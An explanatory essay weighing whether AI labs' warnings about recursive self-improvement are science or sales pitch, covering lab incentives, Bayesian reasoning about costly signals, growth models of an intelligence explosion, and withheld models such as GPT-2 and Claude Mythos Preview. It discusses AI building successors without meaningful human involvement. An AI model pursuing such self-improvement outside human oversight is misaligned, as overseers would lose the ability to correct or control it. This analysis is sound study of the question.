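# Are AI labs' warnings about recursive self-improvement science or marketing?

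## What the labs are warning about, and the charge that it sells

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and train more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. If each round of improvement comes faster than the last, the predicted result is an intelligence explosion, in which machines become far more capable than humans.

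The best-known warnings about RSI come from labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in a December 2025 blog post that RSI could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". In the same weeks, both companies took their first formal steps towards selling shares to the public. A company that says its technology may escape human control while preparing to sell shares invites the suspicion that its warning is marketing.

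### Three degrees of automation

The labs disagree on what recursive self-improvement means. Some count any AI that helps build better AI, while others count only AI that does the whole job by itself, as Associated Press reporters explained in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Academic usage is even looser. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found researchers applying "self-improvement" to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they produced, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research.

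*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that may run through many AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and a great deal of computing hardware, so the "self" in recursive self-improvement need not be a single program that edits itself. The loop is recursive if the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The term can refer to three quite different situations.

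In the mildest version, a researcher decides what to try and uses a model to write the code or find faults. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

AI could also do most of the research while people choose the questions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading here, and in September 2026 it published an index of its progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On this scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of it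 from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

Full RSI is AI that builds its successor without meaningful human involvement. Anthropic's index put none of the work it measured at that level, and Favaro and Clark wrote in June, "We are not there yet". Clark nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 a person will be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to work on its own. OpenAI has named March 2028. The idea of an intelligence explosion applies mainly to this third situation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, says an explosive transition is most likely if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously and across a wide range of abilities.

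Much of the public argument goes wrong because people take evidence for one situation as evidence for another. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, note that some observers see AI's growing part in the labs' research as a sign that full automation is coming. Those observers may be right, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly objects that more AI participation does not by itself show a sustained loop. A lab could hand over nine tenths of its tasks and still depend on people for the last tenth, which is deciding whether the rest was worth doing. Anthropic concedes that Claude is weakest in the judgement needed to choose goals. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and it is good evidence that the second situation is arriving, but a share of tasks cannot show how far off the third is.

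### How the labs earn their money

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models through subscriptions for individuals and larger contracts for businesses. Both companies depend on investors because training frontier models is extremely expensive. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* pointed out that Anthropic is selling Claude as a revolution in productivity while warning that the same trend may call for a global emergency brake.

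In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the catastrophic risks of AI. Seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, as The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* recounts. By June, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion. Employees have a financial stake too. More than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold a combined $6.6 billion of shares in a single offer.

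The seventeen days are weaker evidence than they seem, because investors do not usually settle a deal of that size in two and a half weeks, and Anthropic warns so often that some warning will come shortly before almost any funding round. The start-ups are better evidence that the prospect of RSI attracts money. The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence, which wants AI to develop a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs", had raised $650 million, and that Inherent, which is also pursuing RSI, had raised $50 million. Both companies offer investors RSI as the goal, so when the labs call RSI a danger, they are describing something investors already fund, whatever the labs intend.

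### The charge

Calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful, and the labs are selling that power. The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

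The labs' warnings reach several audiences. Investors hear that the returns could be enormous, and business customers hear that the tool is capable and that competitors will soon have it. Talented young researchers hear that no other work matters as much, and that conscientious people should be the ones doing it. The New Republic describes the labs' claim to be the responsible ones as both a moral claim and a "competitive moat". Legislators hear a case for regulation, which a rich company can afford to comply with but a small rival perhaps cannot. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star, the French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument, and the academic Gary Marcus thinks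 the labs' talk of a slowdown sounds like "pre-IPO marketing".

Critics call this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His post, titled "You're Doing it Wrong", as Vice noted, was aimed at critics who took inflated claims about a technology at face value and merely turned the promise into a threat. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, has since applied the term to companies that exaggerate the dangers of their own products to advertise their strength. Richard Seymour uses it the same way for the labs in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect calling their own work supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment.

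The charge is strongest when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Serazio says the alarm is part of the sale "intentional or not". Seymour does not doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, or of Evan Hubinger, who still works there and supported him. Selection could have the effect that cruder versions of the charge attribute to deceit. Founders who believe that a world-changing machine is close will tend to raise more money than founders who doubt it. They hire people who agree with them, and those people write the essays. Even if everyone involved is sincere, the public would still hear more alarm than the evidence supports.

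A warning about recursive self-improvement can also help sell a model, because the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability. A model that could design its successor would also be very good at writing a customer's software. Two critics' comparisons miss this. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the pitch to advertising a microwave oven that cooks your dinner perfectly and leaves your family paralysed. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the risk that its trucks will burst into flames, and calls the labs' version "doom trolling". The risk of fire does not make a truck any better at carrying loads. Smith is right that workers will not like a product that may make them redundant, but the buyer is often their employer.

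### The reply, and what it leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reject the charge on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they say that whether or not talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They say that finding out requires studying the technology, not the executives' schemes.

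This logic is plainly correct. It also separates distrust of the labs from disbelief in the danger, two opinions that people often hold together. Eight days before Seymour's article appeared, the same magazine ran Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the risks as real and the industry's concentrated power as the problem to overcome. Seymour's one argument about the technology is that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. That is relevant to whether a machine would turn against people, but it has little bearing on RSI, which requires AI systems to be good at research but does not require them to have inner goals.

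Some evidence also counts against the cruder versions of the charge. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that many experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the labs often play the danger down. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. They say that when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, he mentioned privacy, disinformation and others but left out the threat to humanity's survival. This evidence makes a simple plot hard to believe. It does not show that RSI is a few years away, which is a newer and narrower claim, because a person can sincerely hold a general fear for a decade and still be wrong about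 the date.

The advice to study the technology is also impractical, because most people cannot do it. Favaro and Clark say themselves that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. For its index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its own internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carry them out, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. An outsider who cites the 26% is relying on Anthropic's choice of tasks, its model's judgments, and its account of the result. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a profit motive can tell us "a little" about how far to trust the executives, and that information matters a good deal to anyone who has only the executives' word to go on.

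### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that, before a company issues a warning, a listener sees a 20% chance that its models will soon build their successors unaided. The listener also needs to estimate how likely the company would be to issue the warning if that claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The figures below are invented to show how the rule works.

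Suppose that the warning is good for business, so that the company would issue it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. The company warns about 18 of the true ones and 48 of the false ones, so 18 of its 66 warnings are correct:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Now take a company that finds warnings expensive. It speaks up with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and only 0.05 if it is false. Out of the same 100 claims it warns about 10 true ones and 4 false ones:

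(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

The second company's warnings are much stronger evidence of danger, even though it stays silent about half of the real dangers. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the first company and 10 for the second. This is why a costly signal, a statement or act that would harm the interests of someone who did not believe it, persuades people when cheap talk does not.

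Sincerity does not change the calculation, because an enthusiast who would see RSI coming whether or not it was coming has the same 0.6 as a cynic. A second warning from the same company, or from a rival with the same incentives, adds less than the first because the two are not independent. The first company's warning still raises belief slightly, from 20% to 27%. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount what a company says, but not to think the danger less likely than before the company spoke. Reassurance needs the same treatment. LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs his own $3 billion AI company, as Alexander notes.

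Nobody knows the true probabilities for Anthropic or OpenAI. Five questions about each warning help to estimate them:

1. What did the speaker claim? AI that helps researchers is a different claim from AI that replaces them, and a forecast with a date can turn out wrong in a way that "soon" cannot.
2. What evidence did the speaker show? Measurements are harder to produce for a false claim than adjectives are.
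3. Who could check it? An outsider with access to the records can catch an error that a reader of the press release cannot.
4. What did the speaker stand to gain or lose by saying it?
5. What happened afterwards? With enough outcomes, a track record can take the place of invented figures.

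## The technical argument, which is older than the labs

The idea that machines might design their own successors is older than the AI labs. I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper was based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

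Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". A better designer might build something only slightly better than itself. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or each generation might take just as long to build. Most of the technical work since 1965 has been about these gaps in the argument.

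### From Good to Yudkowsky

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff calculated how quickly recursive self-improvement could proceed, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI takes over the research behind those doublings. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the calculation predicts infinite speed by the end of the fourth year.

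The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He split it into three steps: people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, this will lead to more intelligent AI, and that will lead to far more intelligent AI. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, and Chalmers listed what might, including disasters, deliberate restraint and diminishing returns. He also made explicit Good's unstated premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He allowed centuries for the first step.

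Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) he framed self-improvement as a question of returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it sets off more than one. He thought the returns were probably high enough for the process to grow, but his evidence came from such things as the evolution of human brains, and he presented the paper partly as a call for someone to measure the returns.

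None of these authors had a model to sell. Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Chalmers drew a professor's salary. But Good did want an ultraintelligent machine built. His paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of one, which is also an argument for funding the research. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The page of quotations at organism.earth leaves out that condition, but a book extract on Bookmate includes it.

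Yudkowsky's financial incentives were the closest to those of the labs today. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit funded by donations, and people who find his argument convincing are the most likely donors. But donors got no shares, and the sums were tiny next to a modern funding round. This history rules out the charge that the labs made up the intelligence explosion to raise money, though they could still have adopted an old idea because it is good marketing.

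### A model of the loop

The modern version borrows from the economics of growth. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set it out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

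Their toy example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

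The general model depends on one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into the problem.

To double efficiency once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Once AI does the research, each doubling also doubles the workforce, because twice as many AI researchers fit on the same chips. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore:

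2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2 this comes to 0.89, so each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last and growth speeds up. With r = 0.7 it comes to 1.35, so each takes about 35% longer and growth fades. At exactly r = 1 the pace never changes. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go like this:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 27 days | 41 days |
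| Third | 24 days | 55 days |
| Fourth | 22 days | 74 days |
| Fifth | 19 days | 100 days |
| Total, for a 32-fold gain | about 4 months | about 10 months |

Even the fading case produces a 32-fold gain in under a year. The starting pace matters a great deal at first, and the one-month start is only an illustration. Eth and Davidson guess that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that a vast AI workforce might cut this to a month or two. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses separate parameters for r, the initial speed-up, the distance to the ultimate limits of software, and the waste from many researchers working in parallel.

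If the r = 1.2 column went on for ever, efficiency would become infinite after a little over nine months. Ord notes that nobody in the field expects that, and he explains one reason the equations go wrong. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI has to finish a successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If there is some minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but capability can't become infinite in finite time.

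Ord also complains that the model counts workers but leaves out how clever they are. Doubling efficiency gives a lab twice as many copies of the same researcher. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists studied diminishing returns to research long before applying them to AI. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors found that keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity was falling in farming and medicine. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that critics of the intelligence explosion, including the AI researcher François Chollet, have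 relied on diminishing returns of this kind.

The objection does not settle the matter, because chip research became much harder and still had an r far above 1. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, which makes r roughly 5. Chip research would therefore have sped up if chips had been able to do it themselves, as Solomonoff imagined. Crop yields, by contrast, grew more slowly than the research effort behind them, so their r is below 1. Bloom's finding is the reason the model includes r, and the open question is whether r for AI software is above or below 1.

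*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose versions anyone can download and play against each other. The estimate for Stockfish was 0.825, which would make each doubling take roughly 16% longer than the last. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software had wide ranges.

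They were frank about the reasons. It is hard to say whether the input should include only the work of the engine's own developers or that of everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count grows much faster than the broad one, and a faster-growing input means a lower r. Often, none of their measures of research effort predicted progress better than assuming that effort made no difference.

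Eth and Davidson give a higher estimate of r. They compared the growth of AI efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Their main source for language models estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, this interval alone allows the highest value of r to be almost three times the lowest.

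Later estimates also fall around the threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers stand to gain if investors believe the calculation, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who work for neither company.

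*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r at almost exactly 1, assuming that efficiency and research inputs, including chips, both triple each year. Other published figures for efficiency growth would change the result substantially. For the first stage of training, the paper lists estimates as low as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. For the whole process, one estimate is tenfold. If research inputs still triple, these rates give an r of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1, so the literature doesn't establish whether r is above or below 1.

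Cunningham and colleagues also extended the model to the present, when AI does only some of the research. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They found that, with r at 1, progress would begin to sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high, and even that works out to only about 9% per point. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

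That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues give, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and the same 9% would be just above it.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

So far the model has researchers in it and no laboratory. AI researchers need chips to try out their ideas, and if chips are what holds them back, a million extra AI researchers will mostly wait in a queue. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put both inputs into a production function, a formula for how much research effort a lab gets from its research compute K and its labour L:

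F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Algorithms, whose quality is A, then improve at this rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here γ is the weight of compute and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes the next step easier or harder, and λ captures the waste when many people work at once. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. Whitfill and Wu fix the number of chips, let AI labour grow with A, and find three cases:

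- If σ is above 1, more careful thinking can replace experiments. An explosion follows if φ + λ > 1, which is the same test as r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, so r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If research budgets are similar, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of the AI estimates above.
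- If σ is below 1, the extra labour runs out of experiments to work on. An explosion then needs φ > 1, in which case a fixed team of humans could have started one without AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how labs responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If labs can easily swap one for the other, they should have bought a lot more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the range where an explosion is possible.

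They then changed one assumption, supposing that a lab needs experiments close to the size of its largest models, which get more expensive as the models grow. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The same 27 observations therefore support both answers, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs 10%. If the true ratio was not a third but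 stayed constant, the first result would change little. The second result is less reliable, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu answer in the second version of their paper that better algorithms stretch the compute for experiments and the compute for the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of large experiments stays the same. The dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. If AI got steadily better at this, compute would be less of a bottleneck.

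On the other side, Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past algorithmic progress had helped mainly at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute. Even if many AI researchers invented much better methods, capabilities would then level off until somebody built more data centres.

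### The part that stays slow

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, described another kind of bottleneck in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if 95% of a job became instantaneous, the whole job would go only 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% would take as long as before. The share of AI research tasks that AI does can therefore suggest a bigger speed-up than it produces. If the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI does help with the rest.

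Eth and Davidson answer that once AI does 95% of the tasks, human researchers can put all their time into the remaining 5%, which will then get 20 times as much effort as today. This is the same 20 as in Amdahl's formula, so they accept the ceiling and point out how high it is. They also assume that people freed from coding can do the remaining tasks, and that 20 times as much effort would finish them 20 times as fast. Neither assumption looks safe if the last 5% consists of deciding which experiments are worth running.

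Amdahl's ceiling can rise, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let a lab run more AI workers on the same chips. Capability gains shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Raising the ceiling takes capability gains, because extra copies of a model that cannot choose a good research question will not help with that task. The r model, which counts copies, assumes the human share has already reached zero. The paper covers only the human bottleneck and leaves out shortages of compute.

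Some of the slow parts involve no people. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. This is Ord's generation time in practice, and it would allow at most four full generations a year. Labs can improve a model after its main training without starting again, and more efficient methods shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either will go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, adds the work of checking that each generation is better, and notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

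### Normal technology, and what the "self" is

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of this would transform the world quickly. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and that the later stages take decades, as they did with electricity. They also question whether more research means more progress, noting that the number of AI papers has soared while researchers have concentrated on the same fashionable ideas.

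The argument about adoption works well for the economy but less well for RSI, because a lab can put a new model to work on its own research almost at once, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they operate. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only "narrow" capabilities, those that help improve algorithms, and could run while the economy barely changed. If they are right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be correct about the pace of change outside the labs even if the labs are correct about the pace inside.

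Their point about fashionable ideas is harder to answer, and Eryk Salvaggio makes a similar one about AI agents in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Salvaggio observes that a team of agents usually consists of many copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. In the growth model, this corresponds to a low λ, meaning that doubling the workforce falls far short of doubling output. Eth and Davidson expect the opposite, because copies can share what they know more easily than people can.

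Salvaggio mainly asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. A loop that improves itself needs some signal of what counts as better. In mathematics and coding, a computer can check the answer, and labs have trained models very effectively on such checks. A computer can't automatically check a choice of research direction, so a person supplies the signal, and the "self" that improves is then a company, including its people.

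He supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The scientists then graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments but failed at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and abandoning approaches that were not working.

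This is direct evidence about the tasks in Amdahl's last 5%, and it agrees with Anthropic's view that judgement is Claude's weak point. It covers only one summer's models, and other results are more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But a successful researcher also has to come up with ideas, which is harder than choosing between them.

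Salvaggio's argument and the study are relevant to whether the model applies yet, but neither estimates r. The model describes what happens once AI does the research. As long as people supply the judgement, doubling the number of AI systems doing research does not double the amount of research done.

### Who can measure it

Anyone can check the algebra, or work through the table above to see that r = 1.2 leads to acceleration. Outsiders can also measure r where the software is open, as Erdil and his colleagues did with Stockfish. A university can test whether small experiments predict the results of larger ones, at least up to the size it can afford. It can also give AI agents unpublished research questions and have experts grade the answers. Public benchmark scores and estimates of training compute show roughly how capability rises with computing power.

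Most of the numbers that would settle the question are inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues listed the public evidence for each term in their model. Good estimates of training compute become scarce after 2024. Outsiders know how many people the labs employ but not how many do research. Cunningham and colleagues wrote "No data available" for the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers, the quantity most directly tied to RSI.

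In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share. Growth from 0.001% to 0.1% would hardly matter. Growth from 0.1% to 10% would mean that research inputs are now growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and r would be lower than their estimate unless efficiency gains have sped up to match.

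The best test of the compute bottleneck would be for a lab to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler and cheaper version, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would be opinions, but from people whose job includes choosing between researchers and compute. Labs have commercial reasons to keep their budgets secret, but those reasons apply less to a three-question survey. Until November 2026, when METR published estimates based on Anthropic's internal data, outsiders had to rely on the labs for most of these quantities or guess them.

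## Three models held back as unsafe: GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Labs have also warned of dangers other than recursive self-improvement, and some of those warnings are old enough to compare with what followed. In three cases, a lab built a model and then held it back, saying it was unsafe. These cases show how accurate the labs' claims of danger have been and what the labs gave up by acting on them, but they can't show how soon AI will build its own successors.

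### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published a research paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

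OpenAI's evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous was mostly a set of writing samples. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the best-known sample, a news report about English-speaking unicorns, from ten attempts. The samples were strikingly fluent for 2019, but OpenAI had no experiment showing that GPT-2 made a disinformation campaign cheaper or more persuasive. It also admitted that it wasn't sure holding the model back was the right decision.

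Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before the announcement, while most scientists could not test it. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, so that it could watch how people used each version before releasing a larger one. Bigger versions came out in May and August, and the full model followed on 5 November. By then the company had "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not found anyone doing it. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the half-size version, public since August, scored 6.72, so by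 the autumn withholding the full model gave the public very little protection. Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, built with about $50,000 of computing.

OpenAI made its statement about misuse on the day it released the full model, so the statement mainly covers the smaller versions. A careful spammer might also have escaped notice. Even so, there was no flood of fake text in 2019. Machine-written spam and fake articles became common some years later, with much stronger models. OpenAI had correctly identified a danger of language models in general, but it attributed that danger to a model too weak to cause much of the harm. A warning about RSI could be wrong in the same way.

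OpenAI lost no sales by holding the model back, because it was then a nonprofit with no language model on the market. A month later it set up a company that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. GPT-2's fame may have helped attract the investment, but the order of events is weak evidence of that, as it was with Amodei's essay and Anthropic's funding round. Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic.

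### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them. It did not put the model on general sale, but set up Project Glasswing so that companies could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that the project limited the model to a few major technology companies. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for this work.

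Claude Mythos Preview revived the suspicions that GPT-2 had raised in 2019. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. Another suspicion was that Anthropic was promoting a product it could not yet ship, since a very large model takes a lot of computing power to serve. Even some people who had spread the warning had doubts. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an explainer video about the model, said in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

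Some outsiders could check Mythos Preview's abilities, however. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. It called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough review of the public evidence. It separates two abilities that an attacker needs and that Anthropic's announcement had joined together. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in a program. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use a known mistake to make the program do something its owner forbids.

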